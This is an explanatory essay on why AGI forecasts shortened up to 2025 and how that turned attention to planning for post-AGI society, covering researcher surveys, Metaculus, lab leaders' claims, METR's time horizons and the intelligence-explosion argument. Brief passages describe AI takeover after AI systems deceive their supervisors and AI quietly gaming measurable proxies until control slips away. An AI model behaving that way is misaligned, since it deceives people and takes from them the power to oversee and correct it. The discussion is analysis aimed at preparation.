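# Shorter AGI timelines and the turn to planning for society after AGI in 2025

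## What the question of society after AGI is, and why it was long put off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. A post-AGI society is the economy, politics and culture of a world that has such AI, where a firm, a ministry or a newspaper no longer needs many people to run it. For years that world was mostly a subject for philosophers and futurists, but during 2025 others took it up. Google DeepMind advertised for someone to study how AGI would affect economics, law, health and education, in a job posting titled *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* with a deadline of 25 April. On 14 July the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues gathered researchers and policy experts for a workshop on possible futures beyond AGI, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.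 A second workshop followed in December, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and by then economists and policy organisations were writing their own proposals.

Forecasts of AGI had moved closer over the same period, so the obvious explanation is that people plan for what they think is near. Another possible explanation is marketing. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* pointed out that no leading laboratory had shown evidence of being about to achieve AGI, and that talk of AGI also helps companies sell AI.

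### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ, and a forecast means little without the definition behind it. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, used a broad one, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Such a system would be like a remote colleague who can do the accounts this month and a translation next month, and who can then learn a job that nobody has thought of yet. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". A 2023 document from OpenAI and Microsoft, which 404 Media cites at second hand, defined it as the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. A system could presumably do that while failing at much of what an ordinary office worker does. Helen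 Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the term "human-level AI" because it is openly vague and invites people to ask "human-level at what?"

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. It is most useful when it gives a range of dates with a probability for each. Toner recalls a 2016 post with an 8,500-word argument that advanced AI had a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. That forecast is a timeline even though it doesn't name a most likely year.

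Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. It is separate from the timeline, which is how long AGI takes to arrive. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman treated the two as the sides of a two-by-two matrix, in which AGI could come soon or late and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. A long timeline with a fast takeoff would give society decades of warning, then perhaps months to rewrite the tax system. If the timeline were short and the takeoff slow, society would have little time to prepare but years to adjust.

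Takeoff speed and the date of AGI may still be correlated, even though either speed can go with either date. Altman thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came early, because there would be less "compute overhang", meaning computing power that has already been built and that a new kind of AI could use all at once. He judged an early AGI with a slow takeoff to be the safest of the four combinations. One commenter on the Alignment Forum suspected that he had reasoned backwards from what his company wanted to do anyway.

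Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If someone tells an assistant to clear an inbox and it deletes every message, it has followed the instruction literally but is misaligned in a small way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to economies and states, which count as aligned to the degree that they satisfy what people want.

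A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and it determines which safeguards to choose. In the AI takeover model, misaligned AI systems seize control, usually suddenly and perhaps after a period of deceiving the people who supervise them. In a structural threat model, the harm comes from incentives and competition among institutions, without any AI plotting it. Shoppers can cause a similar kind of harm when each sensibly orders online until the local shops close, which everyone regrets. Safeguards against a takeover do nothing to prevent structural harm.

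### What the question covers

People who work on post-AGI society generally assume that the technical problem of AI safety will be solved. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the call for the December workshop, the organisers assume that AI will eventually transform the world and that people will be able to control or align it, then ask "what next?"

One immediate question is how people would get an income. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of US GDP for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and most people get the money they spend from wages. If machines do the work, that money goes to the machines' owners unless something redirects it. The December organisers wanted to know which ways of redistributing economic power would be politically stable, which is harder than designing a benefit that works in theory.

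Taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants have leverage over a state because it needs them. AGI therefore raises the question of what a state owes citizens whose work it can do without. At the July workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut protections for their own people. Liam Patell of the research group GovAI responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which competition between only two states has an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare. This result is not a forecast for a world of about two hundred states, but the exchange shows that the question is concrete enough for reasoned debate.

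Ownership may be the least settled part. Duvenaud concluded in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that the best plan anyone had was still roughly to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". If property rights do hold, whoever owns the machines when AGI arrives will keep them, and most people own none. Other questions are what happens to culture when AI systems produce much of it, and what standing the systems themselves have. Google DeepMind included machine consciousness in its new scientist's list of topics.

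### Three reasons for waiting

Before 2025, most people who thought about AGI expected it to be a long way off. In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's technology committee endorsed what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In a footnote, the committee acknowledged that opinions ranged from 2030 to centuries away. As a reason to favor later dates, it noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

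The committee concluded from this that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Besides citing distance, it argued that government should do almost exactly the same things in the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address current security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. That position is respectable for accidents and attacks but weak for incomes, because the Council's remedy for automation was to retrain workers for occupations that complement the machines, which fails if the machines can do those jobs too.

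Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of superintelligence, called the outcome "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the government had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research. By Toner's account, "short timelines" in those years meant that advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years. The other side, she writes, saw no sign that it would come within 30, and either dismissed the problems of AGI as "science fiction" or left them for later. Her examples of what the short-timelines camp wanted were safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security against theft, none of which concerns wages or votes.

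Those priorities make sense given a different belief, that everything else depends on alignment. A tax on AI profits is useless if AI systems have taken over the treasury, so someone with limited time works on preventing a takeover first. Kulveit and colleagues write that misuse and abrupt takeover "have motivated most of the work on AI existential risk", in both technical research and governance. They were arguing for a neglected alternative and had some reason to portray the field as narrow, but the laboratories' own documents support their claim. Google DeepMind's safety report of April 2025 named four areas of risk, including structural risks, but promised, as quoted by 404 Media, "a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment". OpenAI's 2023 plan had a similar balance. Altman described at some length how the company would release and align its models, but on how to govern AI, share its benefits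 and share access to it, he hoped for "a global conversation". He could also point to a cap on investors' returns and to OpenAI's sponsorship of a large universal basic income experiment, so the company had not ignored distribution, but it had no answer to how the benefits should be shared.

The remaining reason was that people expected someone better placed to answer the other questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that people today could reasonably postpone fundamental questions in science and philosophy because a superintelligence "would outperform the current cast of thinkers" on them. The philosopher William MacAskill preferred to leave them to a wiser humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he said of where societies ought to be heading that "the key thing is to punt it". He proposed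 reducing the risk of extinction to nearly zero, keeping as many options open as possible, and then spending perhaps a million years on the question, a period he called the long reflection. Toby Ord built the idea into his strategy in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security?*, in which humanity first reaches safety, then reflects, then achieves its potential. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that with safety secured, "we will have room to breathe".

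Bostrom's and MacAskill's plans differ, as MacAskill pointed out. He thought it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, and wanted them to supply the arguments while people kept the judgement. Both plans address what is ultimately worth having, but not how people would support themselves during the reflection. The usual objection to both is that whoever holds power when AGI arrives may settle much of the outcome before any reflection begins. MacAskill's own position had shifted by November 2025, when he argued in the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* that improving the quality of the future deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe.

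Only one of these beliefs, that AGI is far off, depends on a date. Someone who moved their forecast of AGI from 2060 to 2030 could still consistently believe that alignment comes first and that aligned AI will take care of the rest. Shorter timelines therefore cannot explain the change of 2025 by themselves. The explanation also needs an argument for why AGI being near should weaken the other two beliefs.

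### What existed before 2025

In the meantime, Bostrom returned to the question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he asks what people would do, and what would give their lives meaning, once technology had solved every practical problem. The book is the fullest treatment of this distant outcome. But Bostrom takes the solved world as given, so the book has little on how to reach it or on the institutions that would sustain it.

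Economists began with the near-term effects of automation. Late in the Obama administration, the White House followed the Council's report with another on automation and the economy, and called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans whom the changes would hurt. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz went further in 2018. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise them, earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and people moved on to more complex work, while AI might compete with people across nearly all cognitive work and so bring "worker-replacing technological change". Korinek was still making this case in November 2025, at an event for journalists described in *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* He argued that AGI could also do whatever new jobs people invent, so new jobs would no longer replace lost ones. This work established that people would need income from some source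 other than wages. The economists had much less to say about the politics, in particular about why those who own the machines would keep agreeing to share once they no longer needed anyone's labour.

A smaller strand of work, within AI safety, described catastrophes that arrive slowly. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) imagines AI systems that get very good at improving what people can measure, such as the number of crimes that victims report, while people lose what they care about, such as being safe. Nobody notices a moment when control passes to the AI systems. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on what he called multipolar failure pictured automated companies that trade more and more with one another and use up resources people need to live, with no single system to blame. Both essays offered structural threat models before the idea had much of a following, and *Gradual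 Disempowerment* offers another. Christiano and Critch explained how things go wrong but did not describe a distribution of income, votes and property that would last, and for several years hardly anyone else in AI safety tried to. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced the third of the post-AGI workshops for May 2026, listed both men as speakers, with Christiano's subject given as "A typical, reasonably-good future".

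## How forecasts of AGI shortened up to mid-2025

Most of the measured shortening of AGI timelines happened before 2025. AI researchers brought their combined forecast forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters on the website Metaculus brought theirs forward by more, and had probably made most of that change by then. In early 2025, the heads of AI laboratories added their own dates and claims, and the evaluation group METR published a trend line that could easily be extended to a particular year.

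These forecasts are about different milestones, so someone who says 2027 and someone who says 2047 may agree about the technology but have different machines in mind.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put nearly the same questions to published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that AI Impacts made this definition more demanding than that of an earlier survey, which had asked about a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. An AI system that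 matched an average person in most professions but cost more to run would meet only the older definition.

The 2016 round drew 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061. Six years later the date was 2060. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave 2060, for machines that could do every or almost every task that people do. Its organisers resurveyed a small group of the 2016 respondents, whose forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. Researchers' expectations therefore hardly moved in six years, even though the first large language models arrived in that time.

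Then Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a date of 2047. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, of whom 1,714 answered this question, each giving three pairs of a year and a probability. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

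The direction of this change is more certain than its size. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023, when it had about four times as many participants, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion. The form of the question mattered much more. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. One half put the 50 per cent point 34 years away and the other put it 17 years away, a gap larger than the shift from 2022 to 2023. Even the longer estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

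Two other results make the thirteen-year shift harder to interpret. A group of 774 respondents gave 2116 as the date when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. That was 48 years sooner than in 2022 but almost 70 years later than the date for every task. The gap is puzzling because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. For 32 concrete feats that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved by only one year on average, with 21 coming sooner and 11 later. Researchers had changed their minds much more about when machines would outperform people at everything than about the steps towards it, so some of the shift may reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT.

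But the researchers' record suggests that they erred on the late side. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, judges that AI could do so perhaps in 2023 and definitely by 2024. It also notes that publishing AI research does not make someone good at forecasting, and is sceptical of the specific dates.

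### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Metaculus lets anyone submit a probability distribution for a question and combines the answers. It has two well-known and easily confused questions about AGI. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a set of fairly narrow tests, including a Turing test, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old Atari game. A chatbot wired to a separate game-playing program would not count. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. The question's author and two AI experts vote on any dispute. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2026, from 1,581 forecasters.

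Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), omits the word "weakly" and sets four conditions. One is a two-hour Turing test over text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's question of the same name. Another involves robotic manipulation. In February 2025 the median forecast from 1,499 forecasters was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038.

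80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too lax. An AI that could do any office job but could not handle physical objects would fail to meet it, while an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. The first kind of AI is arguably more important for questions about wages and public finances, and it could arrive before the date Metaculus gives.

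The median forecast on the harder question fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in early 2025. The predicted date moved from around 2070 to 2030, so 40 of those 45 years reflect a change of opinion and the other five reflect the passage of time. In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compiled forecasts that included a median of 2039 for Metaculus and dates of 2040 for the researcher Ajeya Cotra, 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 for the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. If the Metaculus entry is comparable with the 2025 figure, about three-quarters of the fall had taken place by 2023.

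A median also does not show how unsure these forecasters were. Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that in every forecast in Epoch AI's collection, the dates with a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance are at least 50 years apart. For Metaculus the two dates were 2025 and 2193. People who moved their median from 2060 to 2040 had already given the 2020s some probability, and they changed how much.

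A weakness of Metaculus is that people who choose to forecast AI tend to be enthusiastic about it. Superforecasters, who have strong records on political and economic questions, are a partial check. In a 2022 tournament, 33 of them gave a median 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048, on the same definition as Metaculus's harder question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the same tournament gave about a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. But in 2023 Samotsvety, whose members also have excellent records, gave about a 28 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which may account for some of the difference. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely and were already more inclined to think it important, so it is unclear how far their higher forecast reflects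 knowledge or enthusiasm.

### What the heads of the laboratories said

In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is almost fourteen, so the phrase could mean any time from 2030 to 2038.

His next statement got more attention but contained less of a forecast. In *Reflections*, published on 5 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning its aim to superintelligence. As VentureBeat (2025) noted, he gave no date. The closest he came was saying that AI agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and materially change what companies produce. It is also unclear which definition of AGI he meant. OpenAI has described AGI both as systems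 generally smarter than humans and as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work" (quoted in McKay, *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*). A model that excels in exams but can't carry out a project unsupervised might meet the first description but would not meet the second.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that AI with the capabilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". Forethought treats the second statement as a clarification of the first. The second statement is less confident about 2027, but its near-certainty about 2030 is a much stronger claim than any of the surveys or forecasting platforms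 would support. According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies as a group expected AGI in two to five years.

AI company leaders benefit from predicting that AGI is near. A company that expects to build it soon can raise money and recruit more easily than one that expects to need until 2050, and the people who run such companies have probably always been optimistic about AI. Elon Musk spent about a decade promising fully self-driving cars within a year or so. Critics have suspected Amodei of something similar, though his forecasts aren't quite comparable. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system like "a generally well educated human" could be two or three years away, and early in 2025 his date was still about two years off. But the 2023 forecast was about how a model would come across in an hour's conversation, while the later one was about a country of geniuses,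 which would be much more capable. Executives' forecasts should still be adjusted towards later dates, as 80,000 Hours does. It expects progress to be slower than the company leaders think, "but maybe only by a few years". It keeps the adjustment small because the leaders see the next generation of models first and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

Defenders of short timelines reply that people with nothing to sell have shortened their forecasts too. They often cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He shows that someone without a laboratory's interests can hold a short timeline, but his own timeline had not shortened. In 2023 his median for AI that could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs was already 2027, and by the time he was working on the scenario his estimates had moved slightly later.

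Better examples are the surveyed researchers, the Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety, which in 2023 forecast AGI considerably earlier than it had in 2022. Some individual sceptics also shortened their timelines. *Updating my AI timelines* is a post by a forecaster who had offered to bet against people with short timelines and then came substantially closer to their view within the same year. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI known for long timelines, has brought his forecast forward since 2023.

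Much of this movement came before the statements of January and February 2025, so those statements cannot have caused it. The laboratories' products, above all ChatGPT, probably did, but reacting to a product is different from believing what its maker says to promote it. Outsiders' forecasts made after early 2025 are a less independent check, because the outsiders had all read Altman and Amodei. Someone who ignored every executive's forecast would still find a large shift between 2020 and early 2025, but would have little reason to expect AGI in 2026 or 2027 in particular and would more likely settle on the 2030s or 2040s.

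### METR's time horizons

All of these forecasts are opinions. In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled person.

METR's researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One that takes about an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that applies them. One that takes eight hours is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average spent more than 2,500 hours attempting most of the tasks.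 Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no successful attempts, the researchers estimated the time. Each AI model tried every task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or failure.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to that fall for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

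Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit gives values for $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in the brackets is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The value of $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

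Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figures for its horizon as about 55 minutes at 50 per cent success and about 20 minutes at 80 per cent. These two points determine the curve, with $\beta$ at about 1.4 using natural logarithms. On that curve, the model would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in eight or nine four-hour tasks.

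A 50 per cent standard is lenient for work that has to be right, but the tasks were hard for people too. On the two sets of longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which they added in a revision of the paper, reached 110 minutes. On average the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers are more confident in this doubling time than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

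A month of human work is about 167 working hours. Starting from a one-hour horizon, a model would need 7.4 doublings to reach that length, since $\log_2 167 \approx 7.4$, and at seven months each these would take about 52 months. If the trend continues from February 2025, AI would reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2029, which is also Kwa and colleagues' central estimate. Requiring 80 per cent success, and so starting from 20 minutes, delays the date by only eleven months, to the spring of 2030. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continues, the date could be as early as 2027, though Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

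A one-month horizon would not be AGI. Almost all the tasks are software tasks, and the method doesn't test whether the same model could negotiate a contract or run a school. The tasks are also scored automatically, which is rare in real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), also by Ord, notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on tasks with automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks, which is some evidence that the trend applies beyond tidy problems.

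The month is also measured by how long the work would take a newcomer. On a few real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code, and the AI systems performed as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio applied to long projects, 167 hours of work for an outsider would take an experienced member of staff between 9 and 33 hours, and an employer deciding whether to replace that person would care about the shorter time.

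The remaining seven or so doublings may be harder than the earlier ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessors had already made the easier gains by early 2025, and these gains account for part of the trend behind the 2029 date.

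Growth in AI time horizons has not slowed so far. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Doubling every seven months from one hour would have given about four hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons longer than 16 hours.

### How "long" timelines became short

On 1 April 2025 Toner published the essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, a forecast of 10 or 20 years had been considered short. By 2025 short forecasts were five years or less, and many of those who argued for long timelines were saying 10 or 20. Toner thought the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring, even though it had come to sound like the cautious view.

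Erdil's forecast was among the longer ones. His median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, and a forecast of twenty years would have counted as short a decade earlier. His milestone is also easier to reach than that of AI Impacts, since it excludes physical work. Patel, another relative sceptic, had a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a person in any white-collar occupation.

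One reader of the essay replied that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knew in technology. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest AI systems, but thought people in technology were just as likely to underestimate how hard physics is.

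The reply has a good deal of support. Erdil himself wrote that most people in the world would find a median of about 20 years quite aggressive. Even published AI researchers, who are much closer to the technology than physicists, had forecast 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for every occupation. In June 2026 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* still chose 2050, on a strict definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. A minister who consulted academics in the spring of 2025 could easily have been told that there was no hurry. Toner was right about the people who argue over AGI dates, but they are a small group, which includes most of those who later organised workshops and wrote plans for society after AGI.

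## Why a nearer date turns speculation into planning

A forecast of AGI in 2030 is a reason to plan for society after AGI only if some of the work has to start before AGI arrives. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the fullest argument that some work must start early in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They expect AI that can do research to cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI and other technology advance much faster than before. People would then have to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, and would make some of them badly if they had not prepared.

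The argument depends on how quickly AGI would change society as well as on when it arrives. If AGI arrived in 2030 but took fifty years to change the economy, parliaments could respond as the changes came, as they did with electricity. Much of the paper is therefore about how fast change would come once AI can do research.

### From research effort to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with the number of AI systems that companies can run. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) cost $20. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, so the price of a given level of ability had been falling roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI systems each year, while human research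 effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

The paper describes AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort. That ratio comes from dividing percentage growth rates, and a 25-fold increase counts as 2,400 per cent growth. Counting doublings gives a smaller but still very large ratio of about 80, because AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. The 25-fold figure may be too low, because companies can use these gains to run smarter systems instead of more of them.

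Even rapid growth in AI's research effort makes little difference while AI does only a small share of research. Suppose AI did a thousandth as much research as people do, and its effort grew 25-fold a year. It would do a fortieth as much as people after one year, about 60 per cent as much after two, and almost 16 times as much after three. Anyone who judged by AI's contribution in the first year would have seen almost no reason to plan.

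The argument uses AGI forecasts to estimate when AI effort will match human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one. They cite AI's gains on tests of science and programming, and METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They acknowledge that such tests consist of self-contained problems with quick feedback, while researchers have to choose what to work on and may wait days for an experiment to finish. If AI could not do those parts of the job, the speed of human researchers would still limit progress, however many AI systems a company ran.

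More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, so the paper uses a model from the economics of growth. In its standard form the model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is less than one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ is greater than zero because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that to fit a century of progress at the recent rate into ten years, total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

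Their conservative scenario produces far more than that. AI matches human research effort just as limits on electrical power stop training runs from getting bigger, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year. That is about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in their model amounts to more than 300 years of progress. The aggressive scenario adds a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms, and the better systems improve them further. The loop speeds up only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. The paper puts the chance of this at about even.

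The obvious weakness is that research needs laboratories as well as thought. A drug trial can't finish before the patients have had time to respond, however many AI systems work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that the overall rate of progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow fields. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold. Growth in their slower case is still far higher, although they give it as ten-million-fold in one place and ten-billion-fold in another. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

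The allowance is a guess, and the point about averages is weaker than it seems. The paper's reasons for preparing include new weapons and a rush for resources in space, and a century's progress in mathematics would not produce either by itself. Both depend on progress in the slow fields. AI propaganda and automated surveillance depend on it much less, so they could arrive quickly even if laboratory work delayed everything else.

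### Institutions that keep their old pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining that all the developments of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

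The danger comes from what does not speed up, such as how fast people read, how long a minister stays in office and how many meetings it takes to agree a treaty. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The effect is like living through a century with its real dates and inventions while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help a good deal, according to the paper, but a decision that belongs to a cabinet would still have to wait until its ministers made it.

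A decade like that would bring many of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, developments whose handling greatly affects how well the future goes. They include AI takeover, engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and the seizure of a country by a few people who control its AI. The paper also counts opportunities, such as great wealth, which could be widely shared or stay with a few owners.

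Hardly any law covers some of these challenges. If AI systems turn out to have moral standing, there is a case for giving them political representation, but giving every copy a vote would let whichever systems copied themselves fastest decide elections. In space, a country or company with a brief technical lead could claim resources far greater than any on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. Russia still owes much of its power to that land. If technology keeps advancing at its present pace, hardly anyone needs a policy on AI voting rights or claims to resources in space. A near intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, "turns far-future or sci-fi sounding issues into matters of near-term concern".

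### Problems that cannot wait for aligned AI

Many of these challenges would arise only after superintelligence exists, which seems to favour the older plan of working on alignment first and leaving the rest to aligned AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand will help patients only until it does. They also expect both nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for either now beyond having a few experts.

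They give two main tests for which challenges should not wait. One is whether the challenge arrives before AI that can deal with it. A group that wanted to seize a country might need only moderately capable AI, and if it succeeded, it would control whatever more capable AI came later. They think such a seizure could come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI system could take power more easily with help from people who already have some.

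The other test is whether the chance to act will disappear if people wait. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and the paper predicts major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has lasted almost 60 years with little change, so rules made in the 2020s could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Some chances disappear once people know who has won the race to superintelligence. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them, and so might agree to share. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

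The example of the two countries is the most persuasive part of the reply because a more capable AI would not remove the difficulty. It could draft an excellent treaty, but the winner would have no need to sign it. More generally, an aligned system will help to spread power more widely only if its designers or users want that, so the claim that "aligned AI will solve the rest" depends on the people in charge of the AI asking it to.

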